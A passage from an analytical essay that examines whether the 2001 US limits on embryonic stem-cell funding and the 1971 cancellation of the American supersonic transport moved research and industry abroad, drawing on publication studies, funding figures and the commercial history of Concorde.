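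Insulin production in Frankfurt later grew. Hoechst and the American company Pfizer announced a joint insulin project in 1998 and built another large plant there within 28 months. In 2003 Aventis completed a €150 million factory that uses engineered bacteria to make Lantus, a long-acting insulin, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Sanofi took over Aventis in 2004 and now owns the site. According to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024), the site employs about 6,600 people, around 4,000 of them directly or indirectly in insulin, and Sanofi plans to spend €1.3 billion on a new plant there by 2029.

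The Penzberg plant that Boehringer Mannheim expanded in the 1980s also survived. The Swiss company Roche bought Boehringer Mannheim in the late 1990s and made Penzberg one of its main biotechnology centres. University scientists founded BioNTech, Germany's best-known biotechnology company, in Mainz in 2008, so it has no such link to the earlier period. In 2021 it began making Covid-19 vaccine in Marburg, on the old Behringwerke site, where activists in the 1980s had fought Hoechst's plan to produce a genetically engineered anaemia drug.

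## US stem-cell research after the 2001 funding limits

The limits on human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research that President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 applied only to federal funding, whereas West German drug companies had needed a permit before they could use genetically engineered bacteria in a factory. The US limits lasted until March 2009. Researchers have since counted thousands of scientific papers to find out whether the work moved abroad, and they disagree about whether American output fell.

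### What the policy of August 2001 restricted

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998. Scientists usually take the cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, which destroys the embryos. The cells can multiply indefinitely in a dish, so one embryo can give rise to a cell line, a stock that laboratories around the world can share.

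Since the mid-1990s, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress renews every year, has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Thomson had therefore relied on money from a company, Geron. Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research* describes how President Bill Clinton's lawyers got around the rule by arguing that the government could still fund research on the resulting cells if someone else had paid for destroying the embryo. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, invited applications for such grants, but it had awarded none by the time Clinton left office.

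Bush accepted the lawyers' argument and added a cut-off date. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set out the terms:

- Federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed on 9 August 2001.
- It could not pay for making newer lines or for research on them.
- The policy put no limit on private, state or local money.

Work on newer stem-cell lines stayed legal under federal law, though Louisiana and a few other states restricted it. Scientists with federal grants who also worked on newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from their federally funded research, which could mean equipping a second laboratory.

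Bush's policy released the first federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research, but it was more restrictive than the Clinton version scientists had expected. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal funding for making new stem-cell lines, and Bush's policy extended the bar to research using them. This gave laboratories less reason to make new lines, since most potential American users depended on NIH funding.

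More than 60 lines qualified at first, according to Kheriaty, but *International Stem Cell Collaboration* puts the number that scientists could use at 21. Critics complained that many had grown on mouse cells and might be unsafe for patients. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006), a defence of the policy, replied that laboratories had learned to grow them without animal material. It also quoted Bush's reason for the limits, that public money should not "support the further destruction of human life". Research that continued with private or foreign money did not defeat that aim.

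Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to fund research on newer stem-cell lines, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama removed the cut-off date on 9 March 2009. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment remains in force, so federal money still can't pay for making new lines.

### Two estimates of the effect on American research

Both main studies compare hESC research with RNA interference, a method of switching off chosen genes. American scientists pioneered it in the same year as hESCs, and it caused similar excitement but faced no moral opposition or special funding limits. Furman and his co-authors use difference-in-differences. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) mainly compares each country's share of the papers.

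| | Furman and colleagues | Vakili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | Papers citing any of 16 early hESC papers | 1,847 papers on hESCs |
| Period | Up to 2007, with estimates for separate years | 1999–2010, added together |
| Measure | Change in US output relative to foreign output | US share of the world total |
| Comparison | Papers citing 51 early papers on RNA interference | Papers on RNA interference and on other stem cells |
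| Result | US output 35–40% below expectation | US share of 34%, against 34% in RNA interference and 31% in other stem-cell work |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. Furman and his co-authors found that US output fell steeply and then recovered. It was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but the gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. A twelve-year total hides such a pattern because very few of the papers are from the early years. Only 42 of the hESC papers that Vakili and his co-authors counted, or 2%, were published in the five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans had written none of them, the US share for the whole period would hardly have changed.

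The early fall is also less certain than it looks. Furman's team found that US output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, although most papers from that year must have been under way before August. They attribute this to uncertainty after Bush's election victory in December 2000. His administration then put on hold the applications that NIH had invited. But they estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the election can't explain a shortfall in the first months of 2001. Some of the fall probably had another cause or was due to chance. The period before the policy covers only about two years of a very small field.

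The result also depends on which field human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research is compared with. When Furman and his co-authors compared it with other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a significant fall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists who could not get money for hESCs could switch to mouse or adult stem cells. But such switching should have made the fall in hESC research look larger, and it looked smaller than in the comparison with RNA interference. The comparison with other stem-cell research would hide a real loss only if the policy also discouraged that research, perhaps because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell.

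### What counts as a stem-cell paper

In 2006 Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick published a count of 132 papers on human embryonic stem cells and warned of an "international gap". The New Atlantis reported their figures but objected to their conclusion. Americans wrote 3 of the 10 papers published in 2002 and 20 of the 77 published in 2004, so their share fell from 30% to 26% while their output grew almost sevenfold.

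Neither side's figures show whether the policy did harm. Output was growing everywhere, so American growth doesn't show that the policy was harmless, and in a share based on ten papers, each paper counts for ten percentage points. The magazine also reports that Americans wrote 46% of all 132 papers. That would mean they wrote about 38 of the 45 papers from the other years, so the figures probably come from different ways of assigning papers to countries.

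Aaron Levine used citations to compare the US share of human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) papers with the US share in five less controversial fields. Levine's *Trends in the geographic distribution of human embryonic stem-cell research* (2016, an online edition of a much older article) found that the hESC share was significantly lower. It fell sharply in 2003 and stayed low in 2004. In 2008 Levine again classed the United States as an underperformer, this time by comparing hESC research with RNA interference.

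Peter Löser of the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin, with Schirm and other colleagues, disputed this in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (2010). They read through nearly 6,000 search results and kept only the 989 papers that reported experiments with hESCs. American groups led 41% of them. They pointed out that many papers citing Thomson's discovery report no hESC experiments, and many later papers with such experiments don't cite it. The objection also applies to Furman's method, although he and his co-authors reply that citing habits should affect both fields they compare.

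A second paper, *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012), put the US share at 41.2% for 2002–2006 and 41.6% for 2007–2011. The estimates conflict most over 2003. Furman's put US output at its lowest that year, and Levine's show a sharp fall, but Löser's team found that Americans led 14 of the 31 experimental papers, or 45%. The fall therefore appears among papers that cite hESC research but not among those that report experiments with the cells, which is odd if a shortage of money for experiments caused the fall.

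A steady US share from 2002 on can't show what the policy did in 2001, and the share might have been higher without it. Löser and his co-authors accept that the limits may have caused a short delay. The evidence for a large fall is weaker than Furman's headline figure suggests, but it doesn't rule out a setback of two or three years.

### The work of making new cell lines

If the policy did harm, the harm should be clearest in research on making new stem-cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014) sorted 993 papers by subject in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*.

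| Period | US share of all hESC papers | US share of papers on making lines | US papers on making lines | Of these, with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 22% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 2002–2005 | 30% | 14% | 5 | 4 |
| 2006–2008 | 31% | 27% | 30 | 20 |

The American share of work on making human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) lines fell by nearly half after 2001, while the American share of all hESC research rose. China, South Korea and Britain all increased their shares of line-making, then lost some of those gains after 2005. This pattern is consistent with the policy having temporarily moved the work abroad.

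However, the numbers are small. If the United States had kept its 25% share in 2002–2005, it would have published about nine papers instead of five. Moon and Cho's search terms, such as "nuclear transfer techniques" and "clone cells", also pick up cloning research. In those years, the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang published two celebrated papers on cloned stem cells, both of which turned out to be fraudulent.

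American laboratories also made new stem-cell lines with private money. Harvard's lines were available from about 2004, and by 2008 scientists in many countries were using them. According to Löser's 2010 paper, about 13% of the human embryonic stem-cell papers published in 2008 involved at least one Harvard line.

Most scientists, however, kept working with Thomson's original lines, even in countries with much more permissive governments. American groups used lines from his Wisconsin institute in 75% of their papers, which critics blamed on the cut-off date, but the figure was also about 75% in Britain and 90% in Canada. Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues (2013), in *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, likewise found that the choice of lines did not follow national policy. Lines that many laboratories have already studied are easier to work with and make results easier to compare,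 so early popularity tends to last.

### Universities, donors and states that paid instead

NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005 and $88 million in 2008, according to Furman and colleagues. Private funding is harder to add up, but they think it roughly matched public funding in the first years of the policy. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and others each received pledges of more than $10 million.

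Less famous institutions could not raise money as easily as the leading universities. Output from the 25 leading US universities was on average about 33% below the expected level, compared with 46% below at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered soon after 2003, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007.

State governments provided the largest sums. In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and created an agency to award grants. New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Maryland and New York also set up programmes. In 2007 the states provided $250 million for hESC research, according to Vakili and colleagues, nearly three times what NIH spent the following year.

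Little of this state money can have contributed to the first part of the recovery, in 2004 and 2005. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, and lawsuits held up most of California's borrowing until 2007. Furman and his co-authors note that even then laboratories had received only a limited part of the money the states had approved. Donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for the early improvement.

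State money had a visible effect later. Vakili's team found that output from human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) research followed similar trends in all groups of states until about 2007. It then rose quickly in the five states that had begun funding in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never did. California ended up with 30% of American hESC papers and Massachusetts with 12%. States with strong laboratories were more likely to fund the research, but this doesn't easily explain why the trends separated only after funding began. Some of the research probably moved between states.

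The policy may even have raised American spending on stem cells. Supporters of Proposition 71 presented it as an answer to the federal limits, and without those limits they might never have asked voters for $3 billion. NIH would have needed many years to spend that much on hESCs at its 2008 rate.

### Countries that restricted the research itself

German law also set a cut-off date. According to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, it bans making hESC lines and allows scientists to import only those made before a certain date, originally 1 January 2002 and later 1 May 2007. Unlike Bush's cut-off, Germany's applies regardless of who funds the research, so German scientists could not avoid it by finding private funding.

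Vakili and his co-authors compared ten countries that constrained hESC research, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan, with 34 that had more flexible rules. The table shows each group's share of the papers published from about 1999 to 2010.

| | hESCs | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

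The constrained countries' share of hESC papers was about 60% lower than their share of other stem-cell papers. Moon and Cho classify Japan as permissive, but removing it from the constrained group leaves almost the same gap, with 7% of hESC papers and 19% of other stem-cell papers. Restrictions on the research itself therefore seem to have reduced it far more than the American funding limits did. Even so, German scientists published more hESC papers after 2007 than before, often in well-cited journals.

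These shares don't measure how much of the lost German or Italian work moved abroad. Shares add up to 100%, so if one group publishes less, the others' shares rise even if they publish no more than before. The United States and the flexible countries split the remaining hESC papers roughly 40 to 60, almost the same as their split of the remaining papers on other stem cells.

The restrictions elsewhere also mean that Vakili's main result, an American share of 34% in both hESC research and RNA interference, understates what the United States lost. German, Japanese and French laboratories competed at full strength in RNA interference but were largely absent from hESC research, so the American share of hESC research should have been higher than 34%.

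Comparing the United States with only the flexible countries removes this problem. For every 100 papers those countries published in each field, Americans published about 63 on hESCs, 67 on other stem cells and 92 on RNA interference. By this measure, US output of hESC papers was 7% lower than expected from other stem-cell research, or 31% lower than expected from RNA interference. The second figure is close to Furman's estimate for 2004–2007.

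The estimated loss depends more on the comparison field than on which of the two studies is used. Löser and his co-authors argue against using RNA interference as the comparison because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, whereas hESCs were scarce and hard to keep alive. Other stem-cell research needs skills closer to those used in hESC research, so a loss near 7% over the decade seems more likely than one near 31%.

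### What foreign laboratories gained

Furman's method compares American output with foreign output, so even a reliable figure for the American shortfall would not give the displacement rate D. Suppose American and foreign output would each have been 100 papers without the policy. If the policy cut American output to 67 and had no effect abroad, the ratio of American to foreign output would be 0.67 and D would be 0. If American output fell to 80 and foreign output rose to 120 as a result, the ratio would still be 0.67, but D would be 1.

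Interviews suggest that some people abroad saw an opening. Dominique McMahon studied regenerative medicine, which aims to repair the body with new cells, in China, India and Brazil. According to Vakili and colleagues, several interviewees in each country told her the field was a strategic one to enter because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) research.

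Publications give this only limited support. Whatever opportunity its officials saw, China produced only 6% of hESC papers, compared with 11% of papers on other stem cells and 13% of those on RNA interference, fields where the US had no funding limits. India produced 2% of hESC papers, compared with 1% in the other fields, and Brazil was not among the top 16 countries.

Israel and Singapore specialised much more clearly, each producing 4% of hESC papers and about 1% of papers in the other two fields. But Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson on the 1998 discovery, and a group in Singapore was also among the few early centres, so much of the two countries' later work probably continued research they had already begun. The American limits may have encouraged their governments to spend more, though Furman and his co-authors describe foreign funding as very small compared with American funding.

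American scientists also worked with scientists in these countries instead of losing the research to them. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 41% of American hESC papers and 70% of those about making cell lines, compared with 23% of those on RNA interference. Löser's 2010 paper puts the hESC figure at 22%, perhaps because it covers a narrower selection of papers. Furman estimates that American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. The restricted part of a joint project may have been done abroad and the rest in the United States, so only some of the work counts as displacement.

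A few scientists moved, some out of the United States and others into it. Roger Pedersen, a leading hESC researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, announced in July 2001 that he was leaving for Cambridge, England, where public money was available. Bush had not yet announced his policy, so Pedersen was responding to uncertainty about what it would be. Martin Pera, who had led some of the earliest hESC work in Australia, moved to Los Angeles in 2006 to run a new stem-cell centre at the University of Southern California, after California had voted to spend its $3 billion.

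### Whether the limits hastened reprogrammed cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. Scientists call these induced pluripotent stem cells, and making them doesn't require an embryo.

Supporters of Bush's policy took the discovery as proof that science could advance without destroying embryos. The claim that the funding limits hastened it is doubtful. Yamanaka began the project in Japan around 2000, before the American policy, and Japan's own strict rules on hESC research are more likely to have influenced him. The American limits may have given Thomson's group an extra reason to try, but Yamanaka's result in mice had already shown that the idea worked.

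Limits on hESCs could also have slowed the new method, because researchers used hESCs to check whether their reprogrammed cells behaved as they should. Löser's 2010 paper found that 14 of the 16 studies of human reprogrammed cells published in 2008 also used hESCs or material from them, as did 47 of the 66 published in the first nine months of 2009. Thomson argued in the *Washington Post* in December 2007 that the breakthrough had come despite the political restrictions.

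The limits may still have encouraged American laboratories to adopt reprogrammed cells quickly, which would be domestic substitution. American groups led two thirds of the papers on human reprogrammed cells in 2008, well above their 41% share of papers on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs). But Löser and his co-authors give a simpler explanation, that several of the pioneers were American and had a head start. By 2011 the American share of reprogrammed-cell papers had dropped to 49%. Reprogrammed cells also did not quickly replace hESCs. Scientists published about 430 hESC papers in 2011, more than three times as many as in 2005.

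### The pause of 2026

The US government has begun to restrict hESC funding again. On 23 January 2026, NIH paused its review of new lines for its registry, which lists the lines that federally funded scientists may use (NIH 2026). The 503 lines already approved remain eligible, according to AABB's *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies* (2026). A day earlier, the agency had ended funding for research with fetal tissue from elective abortions, but not for work on existing cell lines made from such tissue, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

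NIH also asked the public how scientists could rely less on hESCs, and took comments until 24 April. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said in NIH's announcement that reprogrammed and adult cells had proved useful in research and treatment. Kheriaty and the law professor Carter Snead urged the agency to move its money to such alternatives. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the pause could jeopardise treatments, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Randolph (2026) reported in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, had asked NIH to lift the pause.

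The pause works like Bush's cut-off date, but scientists now have 503 eligible lines instead of 21, and reprogrammed cells can serve many of the same purposes. California also still has a stem-cell agency, for which voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020. The pause most affects scientists who need a line that isn't yet on the list, such as one that carries the mutation for a particular inherited disease.

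## Supersonic airliners after the United States stopped in 1971

In 1971, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Nobody else took over the funding, whereas donors, universities and states paid for some stem-cell research after President Bush limited federal money for it thirty years later. Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with their own supersonic airliners. Supporters of the American SST predicted that foreign manufacturers would take the sales and the jobs, and eventually the country's lead in airliners.

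### Two prototypes and a series of votes

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together, which prompted the American programme. Mel Horwitch, who studied Concorde's influence on US policy, describes a report to President Kennedy from Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency. Halaby warned that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose over 50,000 jobs and its leadership in civil aviation, and a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft. Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport in June 1963, a day after Pan Am ordered Concordes (Bell, 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*).

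The US government wanted to overtake Concorde with a larger and faster aircraft. At the end of 1966 the FAA chose Boeing's design, the 2707. It was to cruise at nearly 1,800 miles per hour, compared with about 1,350 for Concorde (McLean 1985, *Supersonic Cruise Technology*, a NASA history). Aluminium could not withstand the heat at that speed, so Boeing planned to use titanium. It also planned wings that would swing back in flight, but they proved too heavy, and in 1968 it switched to a fixed wing. By then Boeing could not expect the aircraft to enter service before 1978.

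In December 1970 the Senate voted to cut funding for two Boeing prototypes, but a compromise kept the project going until the end of March. The House voted 215–204 on 18 March 1971 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate voted 51–46 against restoring it, according to American Heritage (2000). Bell's figure for the House, 217–203, is from the first of two votes that day. In May the House tried to revive the project, but the Senate refused by 58–37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

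Congress had not forbidden Boeing to build the aircraft, but the government had agreed to pay up to 90% of the development costs. Its SST administrator, William Magruder, thought the chance of finding private money was "extremely remote", according to the news agency NZPA-Reuter. The programme had already cost $864 million. Finishing and testing the prototypes would have cost another $484 million, while ending the contracts would cost about $236 million, so Congress saved only about $250 million on the prototypes. But *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business*, a 1967 CBS report, estimated that getting the first commercial aircraft into service would cost a further $4.5 billion after the prototype.

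### Why Congress turned against the SST

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic path, so one flight across the country could disturb millions of people. Supporters said supersonic airliners would fly faster than sound only over water. In *Here Comes Superplane*, an American Heritage article, a critic doubted that anyone would enforce this limit once airlines had bought the aircraft.

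Scientists also worried that exhaust, which can linger in the stratosphere for years, might thin the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who testified for the SST, discussed a very uncertain estimate of 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. He told senators that this was one person in 20,000, and that someone moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, a mile above sea level, would lose a similar amount of ozone protection. A federal research programme that grew out of the dispute concluded in 1975 that a few dozen Concordes and Soviet SSTs would do little damage, but that a fleet of hundreds could deplete ozone significantly unless engines became cleaner.

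Magruder's side argued that two prototypes could not harm the atmosphere and would help to answer questions about atmospheric effects. Bell doubts that 100 hours of test flights could have answered them. Supporters also promised that the government would recover its money through royalties once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, so they could hardly treat the prototypes as separate from a commercial fleet.

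The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that Concorde was a lemon and the American SST a poor investment, and that the money already spent was no reason to spend more. Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental objections alone would have been enough to defeat the SST. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists as government advisers, attributes the defeat to a widespread public belief that the SST would be a waste of money and a nuisance.

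### What supporters expected to move abroad

The aircraft industry expected about $40 billion in worldwide sales and 100,000 new jobs, according to the CBS report. By 1971 unions and manufacturers were campaigning on a promise of 150,000 jobs. Their newspaper advertisements showed the Soviet Union's SST, the Tupolev Tu-144, as "the best that rubles could buy". The economist Wassily Leontief estimated that the programme would create fewer than 3,000 jobs in the near future and take 10 to 15 years to create 200,000.

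Magruder claimed that an American SST would improve the trade balance by at least $17 billion over 20 years, and Treasury Secretary John Connally put the gain at up to $22 billion. Critics replied that faster flights would also encourage Americans to travel and spend money abroad. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, thought the SST would worsen the trade balance, but said a successful foreign SST would change his assessment.

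Most of the predicted losses depended on a foreign supersonic airliner selling well. If Concorde failed, American airlines would not have to import it and Boeing would not lose customers to it. The supporters' case was therefore strongest if Concorde was a good aircraft, which many of them took for granted.

Magruder's office predicted that the American share of the non-communist jet airliner market would fall by 15 percentage points if the Europeans succeeded with a range of aircraft led by Concorde. Opponents pointed out that this would still leave the United States with 69% of the market. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airliners.

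### Forecasts of a large market

Officials and manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic expected airlines to buy hundreds of SSTs.

| Forecaster | Aircraft expected |
|---|---|
| British government committee, 1959 | 500 long-range SSTs by 1970 |
| British and French industry officials, 1967 | 350 Concordes by 1980, or up to 40% fewer if the boom kept them from flying supersonically over land |
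| Chairman of Concorde's British maker, 1971 | 1,500 Concordes and later versions in service by 2000 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1980 | 300 to 500 more advanced SSTs, limited to supersonic flight over water |

Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Britain, France and the Soviet Union built fewer than 40 supersonic airliners in total, including prototypes. Boeing would have had to sell 300 of its own for the US government to recover its investment.

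According to San José State University, the 1959 committee's figure seems to have been invented. Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) reports the second forecast, and a letter writer in FlightGlobal recalls the third. The British technology minister, Tony Benn, was more cautious. In 1968 he told Parliament that Concorde should sell "in substantial numbers" but refused to estimate how many (Hansard, 1968).

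The American forecast in *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft* is harder to excuse, because by 1980 Concorde had been flying passengers for four years and no private airline had bought one. The forecast assumed a better aircraft than Concorde, but no company has built such an aircraft.

### Concorde and the Tu-144

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968 and Concorde on 2 March 1969, two years before Congress cancelled the American programme. Both were therefore foreign projects already under way that continued after the cancellation.

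Concorde would probably have survived whatever Congress did. The British government tried to withdraw in 1964, after the estimated cost had doubled, but the treaty with France had no exit clause and France refused to release Britain. Prime Minister Harold Wilson later wrote that an international court would almost certainly have made Britain pay half the cost even if it had left. McLean puts the total cost by 1977 at about $4 billion, ten times the 1965 estimate.

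Judging by sales, the cancellation shifted almost no demand from Boeing to Concorde. Airlines had reserved 122 American SSTs, according to HistoryLink, and could have bought Concordes instead. China and Iran signed preliminary agreements for a few in 1972. But 16 airlines already held options on 74 Concordes before the American programme ended, and nearly all of them gave these up. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American customers, dropped theirs in January 1973. Only the state-owned British Airways and Air France took delivery, and they paid far less than full price for some of their aircraft.

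Concorde began passenger flights in January 1976. British Airways eventually claimed to make money from it, but the British and French governments had paid for its development. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after taking off from Paris, killing 109 people on board and four on the ground. The remaining aircraft returned to service in November 2001, and British Airways made the last commercial flight on 24 October 2003, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

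The Tu-144 did much worse. One broke up at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. Passenger service began on 1 November 1977 between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Soviet Kazakhstan. The cabin was cramped and very noisy. Service ended in mid-1978, after about 55 flights, when a newer version caught fire during a test flight and crash-landed. No foreign airline bought the Tu-144, and Invention & Technology reports that 17 were built.

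### The reported Japanese offer

Shortly after the Senate vote in March 1971, the American Broadcasting Company reported that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for the entire American project, and that American aviation companies were trying to form a consortium to keep it out of Japanese hands. Officials in Tokyo denied there was an offer, and NZPA-Reuter found no confirmation in Washington.

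Nobody bought Boeing's supersonic airliner project, and Japan has never built a supersonic airliner. A sale to Japan would have been the clearest case of displacement, since the designs and perhaps some of the engineers would have moved there because Congress had stopped paying. Boeing sold its full-size wooden model to an amusement park operator, who took it to Florida.

The offer may have been only a rumour. Even if it was real, $1 billion would not have paid for both the prototypes and commercial production at the costs CBS reported in 1967. A Japanese owner would also have needed Boeing's help to finish the aircraft and access to American airports to sell it.

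### American noise rules and the market for Concorde

Access to American airports mattered for Concorde too. *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper in March 1971, argued that Americans who had given up their own SST partly for environmental reasons were unlikely to let a foreign one land. It added that only the North Atlantic route had enough passengers to support a fleet of Concordes. If the editorial was right, American opposition to SSTs would reduce supersonic flying abroad and make the displacement rate D negative, as may have happened with GM wheat.

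The United States did let Concorde land, after a fight. It could fly to Washington from May 1976, but the authority that runs New York's airports kept it out until November 1977, when the courts overruled its ban. The delay kept the airlines off what became Concorde's most important route for almost two years.

The FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. This ruled out supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles, and would have applied to Boeing's SST too. In 1978 the FAA added a rule against booms that reach American soil from aircraft offshore. It also set airport noise limits for SSTs, but exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980 (FAA, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). Airlines could keep using the existing Concordes, but any new ones would have needed much quieter engines. By 1978 this made little difference, because the factories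 were finishing the last few aircraft and had no orders for more.

Other governments, including several in western Europe, also restricted supersonic flight over land. In December 1977 British Airways suspended a new Concorde service to Singapore after three return flights because Malaysia objected to the noise. A more permissive American rule would have opened the largest domestic market, but Concorde would still have had to slow down over many other countries.

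### Noise rules, fuel and the Boeing 747

The 1967 forecast gives a rough idea of how much the overland restrictions could have mattered. It projected sales of 350, which a ban on supersonic flight over land could cut to about 210. Concorde fell 336 short of the higher figure, so by that estimate the restrictions explain at most 140 of the missing sales, or about 40%. The rest must have had other causes, including the forecasters' optimism.

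The dates also suggest that the noise rules were not the only problem. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options two months before the FAA issued its final ban, although it had proposed one in 1970 and the airlines must have expected it. The oil crisis of October 1973 came nine months after their decision. According to American Heritage, the airlines did not believe they could sell enough tickets to cover the costs of an aircraft with only about 100 seats. Boeing's 747, which began carrying passengers in 1970, could seat up to 452.

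The oil crisis then made a bad position much worse. Concorde burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as the 747, and Invention & Technology reports that rising fuel prices frightened off potential buyers. If fuel accounts for a fifth of an airline's costs, a doubling of its price raises the total by 20%. For an airline that burns three and a half times as much fuel and has the same other costs, the same doubling raises the total by nearly 50%. Concorde's fares had been too high for most travellers even before the crisis.

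The North Atlantic is the best test, because the overland ban hardly affected flights between London or Paris and New York. Airlines could have flown Concorde at full speed there, on one of the world's busiest and richest routes. Yet no private airline bought a Concorde, even after New York allowed the plane to land. From 1979 the Texas airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in partnership with the two European airlines. These flights had to stay below the speed of sound and attracted few passengers, and Braniff ended them the following year.

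The overland ban may also have damaged Concorde's Atlantic business. Sales for domestic American routes might have kept the factories open, spread the development costs over more aircraft and paid for an improved version with more range and quieter engines. This argument has some force, since early versions of aircraft are often poor and the first 747s had serious engine trouble. But those sales would have had to come from airlines that were already choosing larger, cheaper aircraft.

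The ban may have done more harm to later designs. It prohibited supersonic speed over land no matter how little noise reached the ground, so a company that made a quieter SST would gain no right to fly it that fast over land. *Make America Boom Again*, a think-tank paper (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), called for a noise standard instead. The FAA allowed supersonic test flights by special permission, and in 1973 it said that quieter aircraft might one day be possible, but a manufacturer could not count on the rules changing.

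In the 1990s, Boeing worked on a successor to Concorde, again with a lot of government money. It was the last big American attempt before the current one, and Boeing gave it up because tickets would be too expensive. The company's engineers had planned for supersonic flight only over water, as the ban required. Concorde would probably have failed commercially because of its costs even without the American restrictions, but they made the failure larger and left less reason to try again.

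### Boeing's workers

According to McLean, Boeing laid off about 7,000 people when the programme ended, and General Electric, which was building the engines, laid off 6,000. HistoryLink gives a figure of 7,500 for Boeing's layoffs. Suppliers cut jobs too.

The SST layoffs worsened a recession in Seattle that was already bad and mostly had other causes. Employment at Boeing's Seattle plants fell from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 at the end of 1970, while Congress was still funding the SST. A company spokesman said that only 4,800 jobs in the city depended on the program. Airlines had bought too many aircraft and could not afford more 747s, and military and space budgets were shrinking. The number of scientists and engineers in the American aerospace industry fell from 235,000 in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

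These engineers had little supersonic work to move to abroad. Britain and France already had their own teams, and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to hire Americans. In the United States, NASA continued some supersonic research, spending roughly $8 million to $12 million a year from 1973 to 1981 on the remaining problems, with help from Boeing and other manufacturers. That was a small fraction of the SST's budget, which would have been $290 million in its final year. Some of what engineers had learned also went into ordinary airliners. McLean traces parts of the 747 and the digital displays of the later Boeing 767 to work on the SST.

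### Airbus and the lead in airliners

The ten years in Goldwater's prediction ended in 1981 with American companies still far ahead. That year Boeing delivered more than 200 airliners and the European manufacturer Airbus fewer than 50. Concorde also did not cause the trade losses that Magruder and Connally had warned of, because no American airline bought one.

Airbus eventually caught up, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. It won its customers with aircraft that fly slower than sound, so its success doesn't show that Goldwater's prediction came true two decades late. The first of these aircraft was the A300, a wide-bodied airliner for short and medium routes. France and West Germany had agreed to build it in May 1969, almost two years before Congress voted against the SST.

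Karl Ruppenthal, a Stanford professor of transportation and former airline pilot who opposed the SST, identified the danger better than its supporters did. He warned that Americans would give up important markets if they concentrated on the SST, and thought airlines needed comfortable, efficient aircraft for short routes. If Boeing had spent the 1970s trying to make a titanium SST profitable, it might have had less money and fewer engineers for its other aircraft.

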